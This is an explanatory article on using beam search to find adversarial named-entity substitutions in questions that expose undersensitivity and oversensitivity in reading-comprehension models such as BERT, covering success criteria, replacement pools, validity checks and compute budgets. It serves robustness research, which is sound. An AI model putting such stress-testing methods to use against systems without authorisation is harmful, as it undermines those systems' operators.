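# Beam search for adversarial question edits: replacing named entities under a fixed compute budget

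## What counts as a successful edit

Reading comprehension is a natural-language processing task in which a model answers a question from an accompanying passage. The model returns an answer, typically a stretch of words copied from the passage, along with a probability for that answer. Researchers score these models on fixed sets of questions, and a model can score well while using only part of each question. A harder test is to edit the question and check what happens to the answer. The edits here replace named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like, which an automatic tagger finds) with other names of the same type. One question allows thousands of such replacements, and far more in combination, so testers use beam search to look for revealing ones, keeping only a few of the best edited questions at each step. They need to define success before running the search.

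That definition depends partly on whether the model may decline to answer. In SQuAD1.1, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every question about a Wikipedia paragraph has its answer in that paragraph, so a model always has to pick something. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) created SQuAD2.0 by adding 53,775 questions whose answers are not in the paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to resemble the answerable ones, and each paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The models in that study estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when the estimate passed a threshold. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) collected 119,633 questions on CNN articles. The question writers saw only a headline and summary points, so some of them asked about things the article didn't cover. About 9.5% of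 the questions have an agreed "null" answer. Models for both datasets can return a NoAnswer label.

The central study of name replacement, *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020), tested BERT, a language model widely used at the time, after training it on SQuAD2.0. In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answered San Mateo with probability 0.98. The search then replaced Fort Caroline in the question with a person's name, Robert Oppenheimer, presumably because of a tagging error. BERT still answered San Mateo, with probability 0.99.

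### Four outcomes of an edit

Judging a response like that takes two facts: whether the edit changed the correct answer, and whether the model changed its own.

| | The model changes its answer | The model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The edit changes the correct answer** | Appropriate. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?", and the model moves from a name to NoAnswer. | **Undersensitivity.** "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" still yields San Mateo. |
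| **The edit leaves the correct answer alone** | **Oversensitivity.** "What is David Guetta's occupation?" yields DJ; "What is Jack Back's occupation?" yields actor. Jack Back is a pseudonym of Guetta's. | Appropriate. "In what city was J. M. Coetzee born?" yields Cape Town, with or without the full stops in the name. |

The monks example is hypothetical. The Guetta and Coetzee answers come from Pythia-12B, an open language model. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) questioned it in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* without giving it a passage, so it had to answer from memory.

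The row describes the edit. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines meaning preservation as a property of the perturbation, not of the model. A tester therefore has to determine the row without relying on how the model reacted. Both rows matter because a model that gave one fixed answer to everything would never be oversensitive, and a model that changed its answer at every edit would never be undersensitive.

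The table leaves out one kind of error, in which a model drops its old answer, as it should, but gives a new one that is also wrong. This is not undersensitivity, so a search for retained answers will not count it.

### Why a new name usually calls for a new answer

A passage generally states facts about particular people and places. If a tester draws a replacement from a list of thousands of names, the passage will rarely state the same fact about the new person or place, and often will not mention them at all. The correct answer then becomes NoAnswer, or occasionally another part of the passage. Either way, the passage no longer supports the old answer, and a model that keeps it has given the name too little weight. There are exceptions, but Welbl and colleagues judged 84% of a sample of successful name edits valid.

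People who write unanswerable questions also replace entities. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions from SQuAD2.0 and found that 21 swapped an entity, number or date. One question is about the sea-level projection in a body's fourth assessment report, but the paragraph gives the projection from the third. Training on SQuAD2.0 therefore exposes a model to edits of this kind, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for its failures.

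A likelier explanation is that models look for an entity of the right type. If a question asks what something was renamed to and the passage offers one new name, the model can find that name without checking what had the old one. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can do fairly well on SQuAD with such shortcuts. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), 29.9% of errors still consisted of picking the wrong entity of the right type, such as California for Texas.

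The argument is weaker on SQuAD1.1, because a model that has never seen an unanswerable question has no appropriate way to respond to one. Welbl and colleagues ran their smallest search (one substitution, 32 sampled replacements) on both versions of the dataset. It found edits that left the model's answer unchanged for 70% of questions on SQuAD1.1 and 34% on SQuAD2.0. They took the gap as evidence that training on unanswerable questions helps, but warned that the SQuAD1.1 figure is hard to interpret.

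### Edits that should change nothing

Other edits leave the correct answer unchanged, so the model's answer should not change either. Suppose option B is correct in a multiple-choice question about drugs. Replacing the drug in option D with another equally wrong drug leaves B correct, and a model that moves from B to C has failed. Replacing a name with an alias should also leave the answer unchanged. Nishida and colleagues recently used Wikipedia's redirect pages, which forward a reader from "NYT" to "The New York Times", to build 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name used for the subject. None of the 13 language models they tested, which ranged from small research models to GPT-4o-mini, was fully consistent. Changes of spelling or punctuation reduced consistency the least. Aliases and abbreviations reduced it more, and initialisms were especially hard.

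Nishida and colleagues' measure is slightly narrower than oversensitivity as the table defines it. They call a pair inconsistent when one answer is right and the other wrong, so a model that gives two different wrong answers counts as consistent. The measure also counts edits that turn a wrong answer into a right one. For example, Pythia-12B got José García Castro's sport wrong under that name but right under "Pepillo II".

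*Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2023) describes EntSwap, which replaces names with ones of African origin in the passage, question and answer together. The passage still supports the question, so the model should return the renamed version of its old answer.

### The two conditions

Write x = (t, q) for a passage t and a question q, and x′ = (t, q′) for the same passage with an edited question. Let f(x) be the answer the model returns, P(a | x) the probability it gives to an answer a, and c(x) the correct answer, which may be NoAnswer. Let ŷ = f(x) be the model's answer to the original question. An edit succeeds in showing undersensitivity when

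c(x′) ≠ c(x), f(x′) = ŷ, and P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x).

It succeeds in showing oversensitivity when

c(x′) = c(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The search can check the parts that involve f and P by running the model. It has no access to c, so for that part it relies on how the tester built the edits. ŷ is the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Welbl and colleagues excluded only the questions to which the model had already returned NoAnswer, because an unanswerable question most likely stays unanswerable under a new name, so the model would be right to keep NoAnswer.

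The inequality is stricter than necessary to catch a retained answer. Welbl and colleagues wanted to exclude cases in which the model keeps its answer with lower probability, and called the requirement conservative. A drop from 0.98 to 0.70 would suggest that the model treated the new name as evidence against San Mateo, but not enough to change its answer. A rise can't be explained this way, because the model has become more confident after the edit replaced relevant information with irrelevant information. The difference between the two probabilities also gives the search a number to maximise.

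Success rates under this strict condition understate how often answers stay the same after an edit. A question about Oppenheimer gets the same wrong answer whether the probability of that answer is 0.99 or 0.97, but only 0.99 counts as a success. The increases in probability are often tiny. In one published example, the probability rises from 0.998 to 0.999, which matters little except as evidence that it did not fall.

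The inequality does not guarantee that the answer stays the same, so that must be checked separately. If ŷ starts with a probability of at least one half, any increase keeps it the most probable answer. Below one half, ŷ can gain probability and still fall behind another answer that gained more. Welbl and colleagues print a successful edit in this range, where swapping an ordinary word raised the answer's probability from 0.38 to 0.40.

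Both conditions require a tester to tell whether two answers are the same. Comparing strings is enough when a model copies words from the passage, but answers that a model writes itself are harder to compare. *SAGE-QA* (2026) gives a SQuAD2.0 question on the travelling salesman problem for which a correct, freely worded answer scores zero on exact match. A tester who compared strings would mistake a reworded answer for a new one, which would inflate oversensitivity and hide undersensitivity. Chat models also lack a NoAnswer label, so someone has to decide which replies count as NoAnswer. For underspecified questions, *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts a request for clarification or a reply that sets out several perspectives, and rejects a single answer without a disclaimer.

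### Whether a name swap is an attack

Welbl and colleagues call a successful edit an undersensitivity attack, but Kumar and Mishra (2026) would not. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, they studied question answering over a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by named relations. They reserve the word "attack" for edits that preserve the correct answer, which they verified by querying the database. Swapping the entity changes the correct answer by design, so they class it as a diagnostic only.

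The swap was devastating all the same. On ComplexWebQuestions, one of their two main benchmarks, the share of questions for which the linker found a correct starting entity fell from 57.4% to 23.1%, and on WebQSP, the other, from 68.3% to 14.1%. Exact-match accuracy went from 52.9% to 0.31% and from 74.3% to 0.06%. Part of the first collapse is built in, since 45.6% of the edited ComplexWebQuestions items had no answer in the graph. Faulty linking explains much of the rest: when the researchers supplied the new entity by hand and rebuilt the retrieved graph around it, accuracy recovered to 8.2% and 44.6%. (Some of the paper's tables label the swap "entity alias", which would be an answer-preserving edit. It is not one.)

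None of these figures is an undersensitivity rate, because Kumar and Mishra did not report how often the system kept its old answer. A system that always kept it would score about as badly as one that returned nonsense. Their reason for the narrower word is sound when accuracy is the measure, because a fall in accuracy is little evidence of poor robustness if the edit has changed the task. Counting retained answers largely avoids that problem. Jia and Liang (2017) used an older, broader definition in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They let an adversary change the passage, the question and the correct answer together, provided that a person would accept the new answer as correct and the new example stays close to the old one. Under that definition, a name swap qualifies if the tester gives the correct new answer.

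### From distracting sentences to replaced names

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the passage and left the question unchanged. To write the sentence, they altered a copy of the question, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign", then added a made-up answer and rewrote the result as a statement. The swaps were meant to make the sentence resemble the question without answering it. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points when the researchers added one such sentence chosen at random.

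Jia and Liang call the weakness "overstability", which can mislead a reader coming from the table above. Their method belongs in the oversensitivity cell, because the correct answer stays the same while the model's answer changes, and Welbl and colleagues group it with semantics-preserving edits. Jia and Liang's term refers to the cause, which is that the model treats a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. The Oppenheimer case has much the same cause but the opposite symptom.

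In 2018 researchers turned to the question itself. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) found that a model for answering questions about images kept more than half its accuracy when every question word except "color" was deleted. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word while the model's answer stayed the same, using beam search to find the shortest such question. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its unchanged answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Human F1 on SQuAD fell from about 81 to 32 when people saw the shortened questions. In another example, the first word removed was "Broncos", the team the question was about. That deletion alone made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence barely changed.

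Deletion is a flawed test because nobody can say how a model should respond when only "did" is left of the question. Welbl and colleagues kept the beam search from Feng and colleagues but replaced names instead of deleting words. The edited question is one a person could ask, and it has a definite correct response.

Their figures describe models from 2020, but the behaviour persists. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the thing being asked about from factual questions, and five language models sought clarification on only 33.7% of the prompts and answered the rest. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, also report that language models routinely answer questions that the given information cannot settle, even though a simple classifier can often detect the problem from the models' internal activations. A model that keeps its answer after an edit may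 therefore still have represented the change in the question internally.

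## Choosing replacement entities and checking the edited questions

A search can only find edits that its list of names allows, and it does not check whether an edited question makes sense. Most of the work of keeping edits valid therefore happens before the search. The tester tags the names in a question, gives each a type, collects replacements for each type, removes unsuitable ones, makes the substitution and checks the result.

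### From tagged text to a pool

Welbl and colleagues collected replacement names from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the SQuAD2.0 training set. They used spaCy, a free software library whose pretrained tagger labels each name by type, and found an average of 5,126 different entities per type. To edit a question, they drew replacements at random from the pool with the same label as the original name. They later built a second pool, with no names in common with the first, to test retrained models. In medicine, a curated vocabulary of drugs or diseases can replace the tagged text.

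The number of entities varies widely between types, around an average of 5,126. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a spaCy tagger over 19,035 SQuAD paragraphs and collected 76,953 entities of eight types, including 25,378 organisations but only 1,439 events. Welbl and colleagues sampled at most 256 replacements when expanding a question, which is fewer than even the number of events, so a shortage of candidates is rarely the problem.

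The coarse labels are a bigger problem. One spaCy label, "geopolitical entity", covers countries, states and cities, so Las Vegas counts as a type-consistent replacement for Italy. Other labels cover dates and quantities, which aren't names. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used finer types, separating countries from states and cities, and splitting personal names into surnames and male, female or neutral first names. In a hand check of 30 examples per entity type, the two main steps (finding the replaceable part of a name and substituting it) were each right 87% to 97% of the time.

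Edited text is more fluent when the replacement has the same type as the original entity. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced answers inside passages and graded 80 to 100 examples of each method by hand. When they chose a replacement of the wrong type, such as the United Nations for Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven, only 16% of the results were fluent. Same-type replacements drawn from other answers in the dataset reached 84%. Same-type replacements from Wikidata, a public database of entities, reached 98%, the same as unedited passages, when the researchers also controlled how well known the new entity was. Wikidata's types are probably cleaner than a tagger's, which may explain the higher score, but the study did not isolate the reason.

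### Names compared with ordinary words

Besides replacing named entities, Welbl and colleagues swapped single words for others with the same part of speech, such as one noun for another, from pools averaging 2,337 words per tag. They left out eleven tags whose replacements often changed little or broke the sentence, including determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, question words and two verb forms. One of those verb forms is the past tense, so the paper's example of "patronized" becoming "betrayed" should not have been possible in the final setup.

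Replacing ordinary words succeeded on more than 60% of questions with the smallest search and up to 95% with larger ones, while replacing names succeeded on little more than half even with the largest budget. However, many of the extra successes were faulty questions. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful edits of each kind, from searches that sampled up to 256 replacements at a time and allowed up to six substitutions.

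| Verdict | Names | Ordinary words | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 84% | 51% | "When did Tuvalu withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" (originally the United States) |
| Syntax error | 6% | 10% | "What would platform lower if there were fewer people?" |
| Incoherent | 5% | 24% | "Who built the monks?" |
| Same correct answer | 5% | 15% | "What were the every year carriage fees for the channels?" (originally "annual") |

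The last example is a name edit, presumably because the tagger labelled "annual" as a date and the pool of dates contained "every year".

With only 100 edits, the 95% interval runs from roughly 76% to 90% around the 84% for names and from about 41% to 61% around the 51% for ordinary words, so sampling error does not explain the advantage of names. These intervals don't account for disagreement over what "valid" means, and the labels were generous. Welbl and colleagues counted "What does the EU's digimon rest on?" as valid, along with a name edit that asks about the cricket ground of the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited. The passage answers neither question, but a stricter reader might call both incoherent. Stricter labels would lower both figures, and probably the one for ordinary words more.

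The 84% also depends on the model. The inspected edits came from a search for edits that don't change the model's answer, which favours edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. These faulty edits are therefore likely to be more common among successful edits than in a random sample. If a newer model makes fewer real errors, faulty edits will make up a larger share of the successful ones. A tester can't assume that the 84% found for BERT applies to another model, and needs to inspect successful edits for each model.

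### Faults to look for

Welbl and colleagues attribute most of the syntax errors to wrong tags. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, found that part-of-speech tagging and parsing were notably worse on questions than on statements, because the texts used to train such tools contain few questions. A partial remedy is to tag the name in the passage, where it usually appears in an ordinary statement, and copy that tag to the question.

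Taggers also cut names in the wrong place. One of Gautam and colleagues' edits reads "In 1957, the Saar Protectorate rejoined the Hohenzollern as which city?" It replaced "Federal Republic" with the second half of "Württemberg-Hohenzollern", a former German state mentioned in the passage. The types also clash, because Hohenzollern on its own is better known as a dynasty. Taggers can make the same mistake with the name being replaced. For example, replacing only "Washington" in "Washington Post" leaves a phrase that names something other than the newspaper, or doesn't name anything.

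Aliases, which leave the correct answer unchanged, are harder to screen out. Gautam and colleagues tried two ways of spotting them: software that works out which expressions refer to the same thing, and a simple rule that treats "Beyoncé" and "Beyoncé Giselle Knowles" as one person because the first string is part of the second. The simple rule was faster and more accurate, but neither method matched "Beyoncé" with "Beyonce". Removing accents before comparing names would fix that case, but a tester needs a list of known aliases to match David Guetta with Jack Back. Wikidata has such lists, which Longpre and colleagues used to create alias swaps on purpose.

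Sometimes the new name refers to someone else but fits the passage equally well. According to a passage in Gautam and colleagues' data, Grieg, Rimsky-Korsakov and Dvořák all echoed the traditional music of their homelands. If a question asks what kind of music Grieg and Dvořák used, replacing Dvořák with "Nikolai Rimsky" doesn't change the answer, so the edit is invalid.

Another of their examples looks similar but comes out differently. The passage says that the video game *Twilight Princess* came out in North America in November 2006 and in Japan the following month. Asking about Japan instead of North America produces a question that a reader can answer, which is a failure for Gautam and colleagues, who wanted unanswerable questions. For a test of undersensitivity the edit is fine, because the correct answer has moved to December and a model that still gives November is wrong. (A model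 that can only copy words from the passage has no way to write "December 2006", so its appropriate response is NoAnswer.)

A name may also matter so little to the question that readers disagree about whether replacing it makes the question unanswerable. In the Fort Caroline example, one of Welbl and colleagues' edits replaces "Spanish" with "Hungarian". A strict reader would say that the passage describes no Hungarian attack, but a more forgiving one would take "Hungarian" for a mistake and answer San Mateo, much as the model might. Replacing the name that identifies the subject of the question gives clearer cases.

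A swap can break a sentence's grammar even when the entity types match. Gautam and colleagues point out that German uses three different prepositions for driving to Singapore, Switzerland and Central Park, so a swap that works in English needs further changes to the German sentence.

### A current replacement pipeline

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) has a much longer list of safeguards. Setiawan tested whether small language models decline to answer when a passage supports the wrong answer. That study kept the question and replaced the correct answer in the passage, whereas the search described here edits the question. Finding a suitable replacement is difficult in much the same ways.

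Setiawan built the pool with GLiNER, a tagger that takes entity types as plain-language labels, and sorted the names into seven types. Setiawan then filtered out names with digits, names longer than five words, and generic terms such as "president" or "congress". Another filter kept nationalities out of the place pools so that "American" could not replace a country.

Two further checks deal with aliases and leftovers:

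- **Aliases.** The pipeline rejects a replacement if all the words of the shorter name occur in the longer one. "Shula" therefore cannot replace "Don Shula". The rule has no effect on aliases that share no words.
- **Leakage.** After the swap, the pipeline compares strings, ignoring superficial differences in form, to confirm that the correct answer no longer appears in the passage. It also skips some risky questions in advance, for example when the passage gives a person's birth name in brackets and that name overlaps with the answer.

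Setiawan started with 500 questions from each of two datasets. Natural Questions contains real search queries, mostly answerable from a single passage, and HotpotQA contains questions that combine facts from two passages. An acceptable swap existed for 202 of the Natural Questions queries (40.4%) and 330 of the HotpotQA questions (66.0%). The questions with an acceptable swap were easier than the excluded ones. When the models were given the correct passages, their exact-match scores were 22.6 points higher on these questions for Natural Questions and 10.7 points higher for HotpotQA. Strict filtering changes which questions a test covers, so testers should report how many questions they removed.

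Strict filtering did not remove every bad swap. Setiawan graded 200 of the surviving swaps by hand and found 59% fluent, 28% borderline and 13% broken. Organisations were the worst type, with 41% broken, because the label covers companies, sports teams and political bodies. In one case, Samuel Adams Brewery replaced the Dutch Empire as the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. In a borderline case, Linda Warren replaced Don Shula, but the next sentence still began "Shula retired". The leakage check still reported no leaks in any of the 532 questions, because it looked only for the full answer. The percentages are approximate because Setiawan was the only grader.

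Ju and colleagues, who also replaced answers in passages, describe their automatic checks as necessary but not sufficient. All 200 edits in their audit passed four tests: the new name was present, the old one was gone, the passage had changed and its length was reasonable. The tests would not catch the error in one of their published examples, a biography in which a man is born in "Amritsar, Illinois".

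For a question edit, the equivalent of the leakage check is to search the passage for the *new* name. If the name is absent and is not an alias of the original, the correct answer has probably changed. If it is present, somebody should read the passage.

### A narrow pool or a broad one

Gautam and colleagues took their replacements from the passage itself. For example, they changed a question about the native mammals of Bermuda to ask about the United States, which the same paragraph mentioned. Three annotators rated these questions together with others in which a word had been replaced by its antonym. They judged 97% of the edited questions related to the passage and gave them 2.69 out of 3 for readability, compared with 2.91 for questions written by crowdworkers. The edited questions averaged 0.78 for unanswerability, compared with 0.83 for the crowdworkers' questions. These figures are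 not directly comparable with Welbl and colleagues' 84%, because the rated questions included antonym edits and were not selected by a search.

A narrow pool like this produces natural questions and a demanding test, since a model can't reject a question just because a name is missing from the passage. But it also makes cases like Grieg and Rimsky-Korsakov more likely, and it may offer only two or three replacements, which leaves little to search.

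With a broad pool, the new name is usually absent from the passage, which makes the expected answer easier to establish. Thousands of candidates also give the search far more chances to succeed. But some of the resulting questions are ones nobody would ask, and their oddity may help a model reject them. Setiawan's results offer weak evidence of this. When the broken swaps were removed, the rate at which models wrongly answered rose from 33.0% to 34.1%. This small change also suggests that a modest share of odd swaps need not distort a result much.

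Yan and colleagues show that the source of the names can matter much more. They renamed the answer throughout the passage and question, so a good model should have returned the new name. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages from the web, BERT's exact-match score fell from 73.4% to 59.0% with names taken from other answers in the test set, to 50.4% with names from real-world databases, and to 25.4% with random strings. On SQuAD, the same three pools of names lowered the score by less than five points. Two testers using different pools could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also describes the pool.

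None of these studies ran the same search over both kinds of pool. For a first test, a broad pool with fine-grained entity types seems better. It would swap countries for countries and surnames for surnames, and exclude names from the passage and their known aliases. Names from the passage can then be used in a separate, smaller test where a person reads every edit.

### What to ask a checker

The person or model checking an edit should see the passage and both versions of the question, but not the tested model's answer, which might sway the verdict. The checker answers four questions that cover the faults above.

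1. Is the edited question grammatical? Gautam and colleagues told their annotators to set meaning aside here, so that "Do clouds watch television?" would get full marks.
2. Does it ask something definite? "Who built the monks?" does not. A false premise is acceptable: the question about Tuvalu is clear even if Tuvalu never joined the accord.
3. Going only by the passage, what is the correct answer, if there is one? The checker should write it out, because a verdict of "answerable" would not distinguish the Grieg example from the one about Japan.
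4. Could the old and new names refer to the same thing?

The tester then compares the written answer with the correct answer to the original question. Mixing in some unedited questions as a control helps, because human checkers also make mistakes. Longpre and colleagues found that human graders picked the expected answer for only 91% of unedited examples. Gautam and colleagues' three annotators agreed only moderately about which questions were unanswerable (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), so one checker per edit is too few for borderline cases.

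Model checkers are cheaper, but they may answer the third question from memory. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to grade answers against a reference answer. The researchers sometimes replaced the reference with a wrong answer, which the models were still supposed to follow. With random replacements of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. More plausible replacements lowered it less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, so newer models may be much safer as checkers. However, grading against a reference is easier than deciding whether a passage answers a question.

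The checker may also share the weakness under test. Welbl and colleagues ran the same search on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and it succeeded on 34.5% of questions. BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of those questions, compared with 54.7% of all questions. A checker related to the tested model might likewise miss the new name and label the correct answer unchanged, which would discard the edits the tester wants to find. A model from another family is a better choice, but a person should still read random samples of the edits it accepts and rejects. If about 84% of edits are valid, reading 400 instead of 100 narrows the margin of error from about seven percentage points to under four.

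## Running the beam search

Once the pool of names is ready, the tester can run the search. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) defines beam search as a pruned breadth-first search. The program works through a tree of possibilities level by level but expands only a fixed number of entries at each level. Machine translation systems have long used it to build sentences word by word. The search for question edits can stop at any level because every entry is a complete question, whereas most entries in translation are unfinished sentences.

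### The procedure

In the search of Welbl and colleagues, the tester sets three limits: the beam width b (how many edited questions to keep after each step), the candidate cap η (how many replacements to sample for each kept question) and the search depth ρ (how many successive substitutions to allow).

1. Run the model on the original question. Record its answer ŷ and the probability P(ŷ | x). Skip the question if ŷ is NoAnswer.
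2. Start the beam with the original question as its only member.
3. For each question in the beam, draw up to η random replacements of the right type, and make one edited question with each.
4. Run the model on every edited question x′ and compute Δ = P(ŷ | x′) − P(ŷ | x).
5. If Δ > 0 and the model still answers ŷ, stop and record a success.
6. Otherwise, keep the b edited questions with the highest Δ as the new beam.
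7. Return to step 3 with fresh random replacements. After ρ rounds without a success, record a failure.

Welbl and colleagues set the beam width b to 5, as Feng and colleagues had done. Feng and colleagues chose 5 because it gave results comparable to larger beams with a reasonable amount of computation. But they were deleting words, and they narrowed the beam as the question got shorter. Replacing names leaves the number of names unchanged, so the width can stay fixed.

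Almost every question in the beam has a Δ of zero or less, since a positive Δ normally ends the search. Ranking the questions by Δ assumes that an edit which barely lowered the probability is a better starting point than one which lowered it a lot. This is plausible but not guaranteed, so the beam keeps more than one question.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, the question is "When did Peru sign the treaty with Norway?" and the model answers 1921 with probability 0.80. The tester sets b = 2, η = 3 and ρ = 2.

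| Step | Question expanded | Edited pair of countries | Probability of "1921" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peru, Norway | Kenya, Norway | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| 1 | Peru, Norway | Peru, Laos | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| 1 | Peru, Norway | Malta, Norway | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 2 | Kenya, Norway | Kenya, Cuba | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| 2 | Kenya, Norway | Kenya, Iran | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| 2 | Kenya, Norway | Kenya, Chad | 0.69 | −0.11 |
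| 2 | Peru, Laos | Ghana, Laos | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| 2 | Peru, Laos | Fiji, Laos | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| 2 | Peru, Laos | Nepal, Laos | 0.83 | **+0.03** |

No edit succeeds in the first step, so the search keeps the two best, with scores of 0.78 and 0.71. The 0.78 branch yields no successful edit. The 0.71 branch leads to a question about Nepal and Laos, for which the model is more confident in the answer 1921 than it was for the original question.

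Greedy search is the same procedure with b = 1. It would keep only the question about Kenya and Norway, reach 0.76 at best and record a failure. The beam of two finds the success because it also expands a question that looked worse after one step. It would still have missed a success that could be reached only through the question about Malta, at 0.64.

After evaluating the original question, the search in the table uses nine more evaluations, three in the first step and three for each of the two questions in the second. The general bound b·ρ·η is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and greedy search would have used six.

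### The Fort Caroline search

The published example is shorter. For the question about Fort Caroline and the Spanish attack, ŷ is San Mateo, with probability 0.98. The question has two replaceable names, "Fort Caroline" and "Spanish". Welbl and colleagues' illustration includes Fort Knox as one substitute for Fort Caroline. Replacing Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer raises the probability of San Mateo to 0.99. Δ is 0.01, and the search stops without replacing "Spanish".

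This search succeeded after a single substitution, so the beam did not contribute. The first step of beam search is random sampling from the pool, and the two methods differ only when the first round fails.

Stopping at the first success also makes the size of Δ hard to interpret. Across Welbl and colleagues' successful searches, the average probability of the answer rose from 72.9% to 78.2%, and they note that it would have risen further if the searches had continued. The 5.3-point gap is the average size of the first increase found, so it is a poor estimate of the largest increase available.

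### What a search costs

Each step expands at most b questions with at most η replacements each, so it takes at most b·η model evaluations. Over ρ steps, the total is at most b·ρ·η. For Welbl and colleagues' largest search, with b = 5, ρ = 6 and η = 256, the maximum is 7,680 evaluations per question. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) gives the same per-step product for one level of its own beam search, but uses b for the cap on replacements and k for the beam width.

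The bound is a little loose, because the first step has only the original question to expand. That step costs η evaluations and each of the other ρ − 1 steps costs at most b·η, so the total is at most

η + b·η·(ρ − 1) = η(1 + b(ρ − 1)).

With the same settings, this gives 256 × 26 = 6,656. The difference matters most for the smallest search, with η = 32 and ρ = 1. The published bound for that search is 160 evaluations, but it can use only 32, and the beam width has no effect on the search.

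Both counts assume that every question in the beam gets its own η replacements. Welbl and colleagues write that they limit the search "at each step" to η random entities, which could also mean η for the whole step, but then their bound would not need the factor b. The bound also implies that the names in a question share its η replacements, since η replacements for each name would exceed it.

### Compared with trying everything

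In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate that an exhaustive search over a text with W replaceable words, each with T possible substitutes, covers (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions. The added 1 counts the option of leaving a word unchanged, and the subtracted 1 excludes the unedited text. The table applies this formula to names, using Welbl and colleagues' average of 5,126 entities per type. The last column gives the maximum number of edited versions a beam search can try with b = 5 and η = 256 if it replaces each name at most once.

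| Names in the question | Possible edited questions | Beam search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,126 | 256 |
| 2 | 26.3 million | 1,536 |
| 3 | 135 billion | 2,816 |

At 100 evaluations a second, an exhaustive search would take three days for a question with two names and more than 40 years for one with three.

The beam and the candidate cap each reduce the number of evaluations. Yoo and colleagues' beam search has no cap and scores every allowed substitution at every step. On a question with two names, it would need 10,252 evaluations in the first step (5,126 for each name) and 25,630 in the second (5,126 for the remaining name in each of five questions). The total, 35,882, is far below 26.3 million but still large for one question. The cap reduces it to 1,536, but most names in the pool are then tried only if they happen to be sampled.

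A tester with access to the model's internals can avoid much of this sampling. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) used gradients to estimate how every possible character change would affect the model's loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass for each text expanded, so the number of passes grows with b times the number of edits, regardless of the number of candidates. The estimates correlated only moderately with the true changes in loss (rank correlation 0.61). Replacing a whole name is a much larger change than editing a single character, so the estimates may well be worse for names.

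### Questions with one name

The first row of the table needs different treatment because a question with one name has only 5,126 possible edits, fewer than the 6,656 evaluations allowed in the largest beam search.

When a question contains only one named entity, the outcome of a beam search depends on whether it may replace the same name twice, which Welbl and colleagues do not specify. If it may not, the search stops after one step, having tried 256 names, or 5% of the pool. If it may, each later step overwrites the previous replacement. The five questions in the beam differ only in that replacement, so expanding them amounts to drawing five more random samples from the same pool. A full search draws 26 samples of 256 names. If the samples are independent, they will on average miss about 26% of the pool, or some 1,350 names, while using 30% more evaluations than trying every name once.

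For a question with one name, the tester should therefore skip the beam search and try the names in the pool in random order, without repeats, until an edit succeeds or the names run out. If they run out, the tester knows that no single replacement in the pool works, which is more than a failed beam search would show. If the budget is too small to try the whole pool, sampling without repeats is still better than sampling with them.

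Because pool sizes vary between entity types, an exhaustive pass takes little compute for some questions and a lot for others. The tester should compare the size of each name's pool with the compute budget before choosing a method.

The same detail affects longer questions. Welbl and colleagues' search succeeded on questions that averaged 12.3 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so few of these can have contained six names. A search with ρ = 6 must usually have run out of names early or replaced some of them more than once.

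### Carrying earlier questions forward

Plain beam search discards the old beam after every step. Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, point out that a poor choice in the first step then harms everything built on it. They attacked text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. For short texts, they kept all the earlier candidates and added the K = 3 best new ones. For long texts, they ran plain beam search first and used the modified version only if the plain one failed.

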